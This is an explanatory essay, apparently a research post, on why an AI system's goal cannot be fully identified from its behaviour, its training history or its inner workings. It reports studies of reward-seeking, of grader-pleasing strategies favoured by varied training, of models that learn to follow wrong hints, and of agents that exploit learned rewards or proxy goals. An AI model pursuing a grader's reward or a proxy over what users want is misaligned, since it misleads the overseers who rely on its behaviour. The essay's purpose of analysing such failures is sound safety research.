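With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of many random mazes and settings. After 25 mazes, the greedy method's average error was 0.2687, compared with 0.9691 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy method had reached about that level after 16 mazes. The better random method only slightly outperformed an estimate that found the main square but missed all five minor ones, which would have an error of 1. The random methods also seemed to have stopped improving, perhaps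 because more mazes of the type they usually chose would add no information.

### Outcome or reading?

A fixed menu may leave out exactly the environments that matter. Let a state be a pair (outcome, reading), where the outcome is 1 if the room is warm and the reading is 1 if the sensor registers warmth. There are four such states, but suppose that every permitted environment leads only to (0,0) and (1,1). On a scale that gives those two states 0 and 1, four possible goals are:

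| Goal | (0,0) | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reading | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both at once | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns of numbers are the same for all four goals. In any permitted environment, a given policy therefore earns the same total under all four goals, and the same policies are optimal, so testing an agent in every permitted environment would not separate them. But the goals are not behaviourally equivalent, because that requires agreement in all possible environments, including forbidden ones. A forbidden environment that offered a choice between (1,0) and (0,1) would separate the first two goals, since an agent rewarded for the outcome would choose (1,0) and one rewarded for the reading would choose (0,1).

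That choice would not separate the last two goals, because an agent with either goal would be indifferent. The experimenter would need to offer a gamble, such as an even chance of (0,0) or (1,1), as an alternative to (1,0) for certain. An agent that wanted at least one would take (1,0), and an agent that wanted both would take the gamble.

A reward for four states consists of four numbers, and the choice of units fixes two of them. The other two, the rewards of (1,0) and (0,1), are free. The agent's behaviour in the permitted environments reveals only which of (0,0) and (1,1) it prefers. More generally, if there are d states and the agent can reach k of them, not all equally good, experiments can measure at most k − 2 numbers beyond the choice of units, and d − k remain free. For example, a sensor with ten possible readings in a room with ten possible temperatures gives 100 states. If the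 reading always matches the temperature, only ten are reachable, so experiments can measure at most eight numbers and 90 remain free.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Even with unlimited feedback in one environment, how much a learner can identify depends on how the features of possible trajectories differ. In one example, two grids have the same features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid also works in the second, but one learned in the second may fail in the first. For the sensor, any two permitted trajectories differ by the same amount in outcome and in reading, so only the sum of the two weights affects the agent's choices, as with sweetness and calories.

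### Learning from imperfect choices

An agent that always picks the best action shows which action it prefers but not by how much. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that choose better actions more often than worse ones. In the model, these agents maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, and the observer knows the bonus's weight, λ. The observer can then work out how much better one action is than another from how often the agent chooses each. This fixes the reward's scale factor, α.

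Behaviour in one environment still leaves much about an agent's goal undetermined. Suppose an agent can run a heater, which makes the room warm at the next step, or leave it off, which makes the room cold. Let γ be 0.9 and λ be 1. If the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it runs the heater, heating is worth 1 more than not heating. If it instead gets 1.11 for each step it spends in a warm room, heating brings an extra 1.11 one step later, which is worth 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1, at the time of the choice. An agent with either goal therefore heats the room 73% of the time.

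Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit a given policy. If π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, they are

f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·(average of v at the next state)

where v can assign any number to each state. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n·k numbers. The policy supplies only n·(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that this ambiguity remains no matter how rich the data are.

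A second environment can separate the two goals. If the heater stops working but the agent can still switch it on, an agent that likes running the heater will still do so 73% of the time. An agent that likes warmth will do so 50% of the time, because switching it on no longer affects the temperature. Lowering the agents' patience, γ, to 0.45 also separates the goals, because the first agent still heats 73% of the time but the second heats only 62% of the time.

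Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough in their rules or discount factors. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into one that is easier to check. They build a matrix with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state in each environment. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states.

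For the working and broken heaters, with γ at 0.9, the matrix is:

| State and action | Cold, working heater | Warm, working heater | Cold, broken heater | Warm, broken heater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, heat | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cold, off | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Warm, heat | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| Warm, off | −0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

Each row has a 1 for the current state and −0.9 for the next state in each environment. If the state stays the same, the two add up to 0.1. The first row minus the second is (0.9, −0.9, 0, 0), and so is the third minus the fourth, so one row is redundant and the rank is 3. With two states, 2n − 1 is also 3, so the two environments determine the reward up to a constant.

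Rolland and colleagues tried 100 random examples with 18 states and five actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 every time. In a grid of 100 squares, changing the probability of a random move from 0.4 to 0.2 was enough to pass the test, as was keeping the same rules and changing the discount factor. When the rules are only estimates, small errors can make dependent rows look independent, so they also give a margin by which the matrix must pass the test for the conclusion to be safe.

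### States that the agent never visits

Both results assume that the observer knows how the agent behaves in every state. Cao and colleagues obtain this knowledge by watching long enough for every state to recur repeatedly, which requires every state to be accessible. In a related proof for tasks of fixed length, they say that the reward of an inaccessible state cannot be identified. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that, in a fixed environment, changing the reward in situations that have zero probability under the optimal policy does not change behaviour.

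The rank condition can therefore be misleading in the sensor case. The matrix has rows for the states (1,0) and (0,1), and the designer may know what each action would do there. But nobody has seen the agent choose in those states, so the observer lacks the action probabilities that these rows require. With two actions, this leaves four rewards free, one for each action in each state, even if the full matrix has the required rank.

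Visiting every state is not always enough to identify the reward either. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough if one variable, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. An agent that enjoys sunshine collects more reward on sunny days whatever it does, so it has no reason to behave differently from an agent that is indifferent to sunshine. An experimenter who could let the agent control the weather could tell the two apart.

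An observer may be able to predict behaviour without knowing the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent in random directions. They could not identify the reward from any number of agents, and agents beyond the fourth added no information. But the reward recovered from four agents, each facing different winds, led to the right behaviour under a new wind distribution. They also studied a model of a firm that invests while its productivity changes at random. The matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward, yet a reward recovered from two versions of the model predicted the firm's behaviour in a third with much larger productivity shocks.

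The recovered reward is certain to predict behaviour in the new environment exactly when observing an agent there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In the sensor example, suppose behaviour in two permitted environments has determined the rewards of the reachable states up to a constant. Those rewards will predict behaviour in any other permitted environment, but not in the forbidden one, where a single choice by the agent would reveal something new about the reward.

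Restricting the possible rewards can also help identify the goal. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, capital and investment), they could identify all three weights. The same assumption does not help with the sensor, where behaviour reveals only the sum of the two weights.

### Means and ends

An agent's choices often reflect what it expects to happen later, so a means can look like an end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or dislike them and eat them for her health. An observer could test this by offering her ice cream that is as healthy as the vegetables. If she chose the vegetables for her health and prefers the taste of ice cream, she should switch.

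Marklund and colleagues show how a common method for learning rewards from human choices gets this wrong. People choose between pairs of short episodes, and the method assumes they pick the one containing more reward. But people may also consider what is likely to follow each episode. A state's value is the expected future reward from it, relative to the average. If people take value into account and the method compares single steps from the same starting point, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. Healthy food would then get a high reward of its own, even if Alice hates it.

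This mistake can be harmful, even though a state with high value is usually a step towards something good. Marklund and colleagues show this with a simple example that has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and an agent trying to leave it succeeds with a small probability at each step. When it succeeds, it reaches the means, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay, or move on to the end, which has a large reward but returns it to the common state.

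Suppose the reward at the end is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward gives the means +1 instead of −1. Always moving on appears to earn 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the means appears to earn 1 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay at the means forever and actually earn −1 per step, the worst possible result. With these numbers, a learned reward that is 93% true reward and 7% value is enough to cause this failure.

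Marklund and colleagues see a similar pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder. People who played the game properly went on from there to finish the level, but the trained agent stayed there instead of going for the key. Marklund and colleagues think future methods may distinguish means from ends better, but that doing so perfectly may be too difficult. Their theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example, although they expect the problem to arise more widely.

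### Equal averages, equal scores

The methods above assume the agent is pursuing some reward and are used to identify which one. MacDermott and colleagues propose a score for how strongly behaviour supports a particular candidate. For each average utility that a system could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in other respects. They then find which of these policies best predicts the system's choices. The score is how much better that policy predicts them than random guessing does.

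In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The candidate utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction is that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Prediction quality is the average natural logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does:

0.8·log 0.8 + 0.2·log 0.2 = −0.50

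Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because the score is the same whether the system maximises or minimises the utility. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a version that makes the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

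The score cannot separate two candidates with equal averages. Let U1 and U2 be two utilities with the same expected value under every policy:

E[U1 | π] = E[U2 | π] for every policy π

The calculation uses the utility only to determine which policies achieve a given average. These policies are the same for U1 and U2, so the most random of them are also the same, make the same predictions, and give U1 and U2 equal scores. If outcome and reading agree in every reachable situation, they have equal averages under every policy, and so they get equal scores for any behaviour.

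This also applies to some pairs of quantities that take different values. Suppose a sensor reads one degree too high or one degree too low with equal probability, whatever the system does. Its reading never equals the temperature, but the two have the same average under every policy. "The higher the temperature the better" and "the higher the reading the better" therefore get the same score. A system that maximises its average utility would also behave the same way under both, so the experimenter would have to interfere with the sensor to separate them.

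Sometimes the score favours a rival over the goal that actually produced the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues calculated optimal policies for a small grid with a goal region of one to four squares. As the region grew, the score for the actual reward fell, because more policies did well by it and success was weaker evidence of pursuing it. But the best score across a broad class of utilities stayed high, because the policies went to the nearest goal squares and so fitted a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares. At the extreme, any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs, so they advise against scoring a language model on the text it writes.

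### Predicting the next decision

Observers can also be uncertain about an agent's beliefs, even when they know its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system maximises a known utility according to its own model of the world, which observers cannot see. They also assume this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where observers have watched the system. They then examine when this behaviour lets observers rule out at least one possible decision in a new environment.

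In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its utility is 1 if the patient is healthy afterwards and 0 otherwise. Out of every 100 patients, 40 have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all 40 of them, and treatment 0 works for 20. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure.

For the 40 patients who would have had good blood pressure anyway, the drug changes nothing, so treatment 1 still helps 20 more of them than treatment 0. For the other 60, nobody has seen how either treatment works once their blood pressure is good, so the AI could believe anything about the results. If it believes that only treatment 0 works for them, it expects treatment 1 to help 40 patients and treatment 0 to help 80. If it believes that only treatment 1 works for them, it expects treatment 1 to help 100 and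 treatment 0 to help 20. The advantage of treatment 1 is at least −0.4 per patient, and the advantage of treatment 0 is at least −0.8. Neither bound is above zero, so observers cannot rule out either decision, even though they know the AI's exact goal.

In this example, observers can rule out a treatment only if the other one's lead among familiar patients, as a share of all patients, is larger than the share of unfamiliar patients. The lead is 20% and the unfamiliar share is 60%, so they can't rule out either treatment. If 70% of patients naturally had good blood pressure, and treatment 1 still worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, the lead would be 35% and the unfamiliar share 30%, so the AI would certainly not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching the AI in more environments, such as trials that set some of the relevant variables, can tighten the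 bounds. But if the AI learns only that blood pressure will work differently, and observers don't know what change it expects, both bounds fall to −1 and observers can't rule out anything.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a proxy for health instead of health itself. If the proxy registers health for at least 90% of healthy patients, whatever their treatment and blood pressure, the bounds become −0.64 and −0.82. Both bounds are −1 if observers know nothing about how the proxy relates to health.

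If the proxy and health have agreed for every patient so far, healthy or not, and the AI correctly predicts the treatments' effects on its proxy in the original environment, the bounds return to −0.4 and −0.8. The proxy has the same known values as health for the 40 patients whose blood pressure the drug does not change, and the calculation already allows for every possible value for the other 60. Observers can therefore calculate these bounds without knowing whether the AI maximises health or the proxy.

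## Can history or inner workings settle what behaviour leaves open?

Watching the medical AI treat its first patients could not show whether it maximised health or a proxy that had agreed with health every time. But an investigator could also look at how the AI was developed. If its developers kept only the versions that made patients healthy, its goal may be health. The investigator could also trace what happens inside the AI, and might conclude that its goal is the proxy if the inner state that drives its decisions follows the proxy.

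### What is the frog's signal for?

Philosophers developed the appeal to history to explain how brain states can be about things in the world. When something small and dark moves past a frog, part of the frog's visual system enters a certain state, and the frog snaps. Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which such a state represents whatever it has the function of representing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most of these theories identify a thing's function with what selection favoured it for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, since animals have hearts today because pumping helped their ancestors survive and reproduce.

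In *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, Artiga (2011) states the theory in two steps. A state R represents a situation S if the mechanism that produces R has the function of producing it when S occurs. The mechanism has that function if selection favoured it because it produced R when S occurred.

This theory allows representations to be false. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin, even if it secretes none. Similarly, a frog's state can represent a fly when the frog is facing a pellet, in which case the state is false. The theory also makes content depend on the past, so two physically identical animals could represent different things if their ancestors had lived differently.

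But the frog's history fits several answers. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were usually flies, and flies were food. Real frogs eat other prey too, but philosophers keep to flies for simplicity. A state that signalled flies would have occurred at the same moments, and helped the same frogs eat, as one that signalled food or one that signalled small dark moving things. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem, and Artiga considers it probably the most famous objection to teleosemantics.

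### Selection of and selection for

The usual reply borrows a distinction from the philosopher Elliott Sober. His example is a toy cylinder with three levels separated by two layers with holes, which are larger in the upper layer. A child drops in small red balls, medium blue ones and large yellow ones, then shakes it. All the balls that reach the bottom are small and red. Sober says that there was selection *of* red balls and *of* small balls, but selection *for* smallness only, because a ball's size lets it fall through and its colour makes no difference. A small blue ball would also have reached the bottom, and a large red one would not.

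Defenders of teleosemantics reason about the frog in the same way. If the small dark moving things had been pellets, snapping at them would not have fed the frogs, and frogs would not have evolved this mechanism. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. These defenders conclude that the mechanism was selected for detecting flies, and that detecting dark things was only the means. Artiga finds that this kind of reasoning has been used to support several incompatible answers about what the frog represents: a fly (Kim Sterelny), food (Ruth Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro), and something like a nutritious fly (Carolyn Price).

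Goode and Griffiths argued in 1995 that the reasoning proves too much. If flies had not increased frogs' fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did, so by the same logic the frog represents "thing that increases fitness". But that would be true of every evolved signal in every animal, and they would all mean the same. Goode and Griffiths blamed the mistake on comparing descriptions at different levels. Imagine a machine that sorts balls by the light they reflect and keeps the red ones. It makes no sense to ask whether the machine selects for redness or for colour, because redness is a colour. (They concluded that the frog's indeterminacy is real but harmless.)

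Artiga rejects this diagnosis. A ball cannot be red without having a colour, so one of the two comparisons Sober's test requires is impossible to state. But there can be flies that are not food, and food that is not flies.

Artiga himself objects that the ball's colour had no effect in the toy, but every candidate in the frog's case had one. A fly's darkness and movement triggered the snap, and its nutrients kept the frog alive. If flies had lacked any of these, the frogs would have died out or evolved a different visual system. The argument about red triangles requires imagining a different frog as well as a different fly, whereas Sober's test changes the ball but not the toy.

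Artiga also shows that the argument makes what the frog's signal represents depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose flies had lacked the proteins that nourish frogs. Frogs might have switched to another insect that had those proteins. In that case, the argument implies that today's frogs represent the proteins. Or the other insects might have been too fast to catch, so frogs kept eating flies and evolved to digest what flies did contain. Then the argument implies that today's frogs represent flies. But the speed of an insect that frogs never ate has nothing to do with what frogs represent now.

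I find both objections persuasive against the argument about frogs, but neither touches Sober's distinction itself, which does what he designed it to do.

The distinction between "selection for" and "selection of" separates the properties that causally affected selection from those that merely accompanied them, even when the two always occurred together. If every small ball in the world were red, nobody could drop a small blue one into a sorting toy, but anyone could look at the toy's holes and see that they let balls through by size. The frog's candidate goals are successive links in one causal chain, so the distinction gives no reason to pick one over another.

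Only half of Sober's test can be applied to the gerrymandered candidate, "fly, or pellet that looks like a fly", as with red and coloured. A pellet fits this longer description without being a fly, and pellets would have fed no frog, which counts in favour of "fly". But the opposite comparison requires a fly that does not fit the longer description, and there cannot be one. A better reason to prefer "fly" is that the pond never contained a pellet, so pellets cannot have caused anything in the frog's history.

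### Fodor's objection and Sober's reply

Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that selection cannot favour one of two descriptions that always apply together. The arithmetic of selection supports part of this. If a type of frog makes up a share p of the population and leaves w offspring each, its share in the next generation is

p′ = p·w/w̄

where w̄ is the average number of offspring. Suppose 100 frogs react only to flies, 300 react to any small dark moving thing, and 600 are poor hunters. In a pond where all small dark moving things are flies, both kinds of good hunter eat equally well. If they leave two offspring each and the poor hunters leave one, the next generation has 200, 600 and 600. Both kinds of good hunter have spread, but the ratio between them is still one to three. Chance or a difference in the cost of the two nervous systems could change it, but success at catching flies cannot.

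In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini extended the objection to evolutionary theory as a whole. They argued that when two traits always occur together, there could be selection for one and not the other only if a mind did the selecting or if there were laws about which traits selection favours. They believed there was neither. Sober replied in the same year that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and that traits that always occur together can still have different effects. For example, a heart's pumping keeps an animal alive but its sound does not, even if no silent heart has ever existed.

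Biologists can sometimes test whether a trait causes success or merely accompanies it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a 1982 experiment by Malte Andersson on the long-tailed widowbird, whose males have tail feathers about half a metre long. Females might prefer the long tails themselves or something else about the males that have them. Andersson trimmed some males' tails and glued the feathers onto others, and the males with lengthened tails attracted more mates. This result suggests that the long tail is a cause of success, although the paper presents it as a trait that merely accompanies success.

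Sober's reply works for traits with separate effects, such as the heart's pumping and its noise. It helps less with the frog, because "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" all describe the same object, and each names a property that mattered to selection.

### Learning new routes

Fred Dretske discussed a similar case in 1986. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the bacteria swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen would harm them. The function of the magnets might be to indicate where there is little oxygen, or only to indicate the direction of the field around them. A bar magnet held above the water separates the two, because it can lead the bacteria up into the oxygen. But this experiment does not settle which function the magnets have. They may have wrongly indicated that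 there was little oxygen above, or correctly indicated the direction of a field that led the bacteria somewhere harmful.

Dretske proposed that a state represents a distant object, rather than the signals used to detect it, if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that object. Suppose an animal recognises a poisonous plant by the shape of its leaves. Its warning state might represent the plant or just the shape. If the animal also learns the plant's smell, the alternative to the plant becomes "that shape or that smell". As long as the animal can go on learning, no fixed list of signals matches the state throughout the animal's life. The plant is what all the signals have in common, so the state represents the plant.

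Barry Loewer answered that learning ends at death. If the animal learned 17 signals in its life, then "signal 1, or signal 2, and so on up to signal 17" is a complete list, and the state could have had the function of indicating that list all along.

Such a list always exists, but it explains the learning poorly, because the animal picked up its seventeenth signal through that signal's association with the plant, not its place on a list. The problem for Dretske is that every signal was also associated with nausea, which is closer to the animal than the plant is. The animal learned each signal because it felt sick afterwards, so "whatever comes before nausea" explains the learning as well as "poisonous plant" does. The ability to learn new signals rules out any particular sight or smell as the thing represented, but it cannot separate the plant from the nausea that taught the animal to avoid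 it.

### What the user of a signal needs

In Millikan's theory, what a signal represents depends on the part of the system that uses it, not the part that produces it. The signal represents the condition that must hold for its user to do its job in the way that past users did. The frog's tongue and stomach use the signal from its eyes, and their job is to feed the frog. They succeed when the object is food, and once the frog has caught the object, its darkness does nothing to feed the frog, so the signal represents food.

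The same reasoning applies to the thermostat. The boiler, whose job is to keep people warm, uses the sensor's signal. Running the boiler helps when the room is cold, but not when the reading is low and the room is warm. On Millikan's account, the signal therefore represents the room's temperature, even if the temperature and the reading have always matched.

Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's theory in 1992 with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets one kimu see red and makes it like red things. Every morning it climbs a hill to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorfs hunt in the valley at dawn, so the kimu on the hill survives, and its descendants inherit the mutation. The kimu seem to be after red, but they benefited from the absence of snorfs, so the theory implies that their inner state represents a place without snorfs. Pietroski found this absurd, because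 a kimu may never have met a snorf and could not recognise one.

Millikan accepted the implication. Her theory assigns content according to what made the state useful, and the colour red was useful to the kimu only as a way to avoid snorfs. This is consistent, but if someone put a red sheet in the valley at dawn, the kimu would walk down to it and the snorfs would eat them. The content Millikan assigns, a place without snorfs, explains why there are kimu at all, but to predict where they will go we need to know that they seek red. A historical theory can settle which of two coinciding goals a system has and still be a bad guide to what the system will do when the goals diverge.

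### Training as recent selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some versions of teleosemantics count learning as a form of selection, so selection need not take thousands of generations. Reinforcement learning fits this broader notion of selection, and researchers can record every step of it.

Soubki and colleagues show that a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how a trait spreads during such training. Let s be a score for how far an output shows the trait, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the score of a given output never changes, the change in the average level of the trait, T, is

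ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and one training step multiplies the probability of each of those answers by 1.15 and of each other answer by 0.9. The share that agrees rises to 0.4 × 1.15 = 0.46. The covariance between agreeing with the hint and the multiplier is 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06, which equals the increase.

The equation applies whether or not the reward depends on the trait. Soubki and colleagues give the example of Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations, some also had floppy ears and spotted coats. In Sober's terms, there was selection for tameness and selection of floppy ears. The equation measures selection of a trait, and we need separate knowledge of the reward to tell what the selection was for. If two traits have the same score on every output, their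 covariances are also the same, so no record of training can show one spreading without the other.

In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint suggesting an answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the hint was right, trained three copies of the model for each level of hint accuracy, and then tested whether changing an incorrect hint changed the model's answers.

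| Hints correct during training | Copies that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Copies trained without hints answered 99% of the questions correctly, so the model was able to learn the arithmetic. Correct arithmetic would have earned more reward than following hints that were right half the time. Presumably some copies first learned to follow the hints, which was easier, and never stopped.

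On a historical account, training selected for correct answers in every copy. But two copies with the same reward rule and equally accurate hints could end up with different habits because of chance differences between the runs, so knowing what training selected for was not enough to know what a copy had learned. Three copies per condition are too few to estimate how often copies diverge in this way, and hint-following is a simpler trait than a goal, so the result may not extend to goals.

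### What varied training predicts

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more ambitious framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

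A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each environment has its own narrow trick that earns the reward there, and a general strategy earns it everywhere. The general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of each trick. Every training step takes place in one environment and doubles the weight of each strategy that works there. After K steps spread evenly over N environments, the weight of the general strategy relative to any one trick is

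(1/1,000) × 2^(K − K/N)

After 20 steps in a single environment, the general strategy still has a thousandth of the trick's weight, because both have doubled equally often. If the 20 steps are split across two environments, the general strategy and each trick have about the same weight. With ten environments, the general strategy has about 262 times the weight of each trick. In real training, a rare strategy grows more slowly at first because the model seldom tries it and so seldom gets rewarded for it.

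*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model.

In *Physics of RL*, even a very weak initial tendency to seek reward comes to dominate if training is diverse enough, and the rarer the tendency, the more diversity it takes.

These models predict that training in many environments will weaken narrow tricks, but not which of two general strategies will win. As long as the grader always rewards what users want, "do what users want" and "do what the grader rewards" both work in every environment, so their weights double equally often and the ratio between them does not change. If the grader sometimes makes mistakes, doing what the grader rewards earns more, so selection favours that strategy.

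Whether a strategy counts as general also depends on what the training varies. Højmark and colleagues mention an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin would have separated these two strategies, but a thousand new levels with different obstacles and the coin still at the right-hand end would not have.

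There are also more than two general strategies to consider. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning about means. It argues that the same is true of a family of goals related to being selected. Evidence that training favours some goal in this family does not show which one.

The evidence that real training produces reward-seekers is also mixed. Højmark and colleagues found a growing preference for the grader in one training run of o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be right.

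### Opening the machine

Inner workings can settle some questions that neither behaviour nor history can. The behaviour of the machine that sorts metal blocks cannot show whether it sorts by gravitational or inertial mass, but its mechanism can. If we open the machine and find a spring that each block stretches by its weight, the machine responds to gravitational mass. We can then predict that a block with twice the usual gravitational mass for its inertial mass, which nobody can make, would stretch the spring twice as far and go into a bin for heavier blocks. If we find instead that the machine shakes each block and measures how strongly it resists, it responds to inertial mass.

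A thermostat's program can be just as informative. It might contain an instruction to ignore any reading that jumps by five degrees in a second, because the air in a room cannot warm up that fast. In an ordinary home this instruction may never run, so the tenant would not notice it. But anyone who reads the program can tell that the thermostat would ignore such a jump if someone switched on a bright lamp next to the sensor.

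For a system without a readable program, researchers look for two kinds of evidence that it pursues the reading and not the outcome. The first is that one of its inner states follows the reading when the two differ, and the second is that altering that state changes what the system does. Both are necessary because a state can follow the reading without affecting what the system does, or affect what it does while following something else.

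Training can leave a network with many states that only correlate with success. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a language model while it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. They chose five features that initially correlated with correct answers, five that correlated with wrong ones and five unrelated to either. The first group generally became more active and the second less active, although the reward depended only on the answers. A researcher might take one of the rising features for the model's representation of its goal, but would have to alter the feature to learn whether it affected the model's decisions.

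Both kinds of evidence fail when the system reads both candidates off a single signal. Let h be the inner state that the signal produces. Researchers often train a small program, called a probe, to recover a quantity from h, using examples that pair each state with that quantity's value. If the outcome and the reading agree in every reachable situation, the examples for the two are identical, so the same training yields the same probe for both, with the same accuracy. Altering h does not separate them either. If we change h from its value at 18 degrees to its value at 20, the boiler stops, and we can describe this as making the thermostat register either a warmer room or a higher reading.

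### Is there only one explanation of a network?

A neural network has no readable program, so researchers have to work out an explanation from its connections. This field is called mechanistic interpretability.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether mechanistic interpretability's own standards always lead to a single explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

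A network could compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and answer 1 if it finds either. Both methods give the same results for all four possible pairs of inputs, but their intermediate steps differ.

Méloux and colleagues tested two common research strategies. In one, the researcher looks for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interprets what its neurons do. The team found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour with zero error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. In the other strategy, the researcher starts with a proposed procedure and looks for neurons that match its intermediate steps. The researcher tests a match by altering a step in the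 procedure and the matching neurons, then checking whether the procedure and the network give the same output. The team tested only two procedures for "exclusive or". Both achieved the maximum score of 1, and each matched several sets of neurons.

These networks are tiny, and larger ones might allow fewer or more alternative explanations. But the result shows that more than one explanation can pass the same demanding test. A researcher who finds a perfect match for "this network tracks the outcome" still has to check whether "this network tracks the reading" matches equally well.

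### Setting one part at a time

More interventions sometimes restore a single answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two inner nodes A and B copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every node outside it to 0.

| | X = 1 | X = 1, with A set to 0 | X = 0, with A set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
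| Full network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions on single nodes, all three circuits reproduce the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between the one with only A and the one with only B. Setting A by hand rules out both, leaving only the circuit with both nodes.

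Suppose that A carries a signal from a thermometer in the middle of the room, B carries the reading of the sensor on the wall, and nobody can make the two differ from outside. Setting A and B separately inside the system would still show whether it acts on A alone, on B alone, only when both are 1, or when either is 1. These are the four goals from the earlier example with the outcome and the reading. Inner interventions can therefore separate goals that no outer intervention can, if the system has a separate node for each candidate. Someone could object that A is also a reading, since it too comes from an instrument. The experiment shows which signals the system acts on, but not whether its goal is the signal or the thing the signal indicates.

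### Larger networks

Researchers have begun to measure how often explanations of real language models have rivals. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gave models from three families questions in ordinary language and tested every subset of the neurons that an explanation would normally name. Rival explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is more encouraging than the results for tiny networks, but it concerns neurons that produce single answers, and a goal would have to show up across many tasks.

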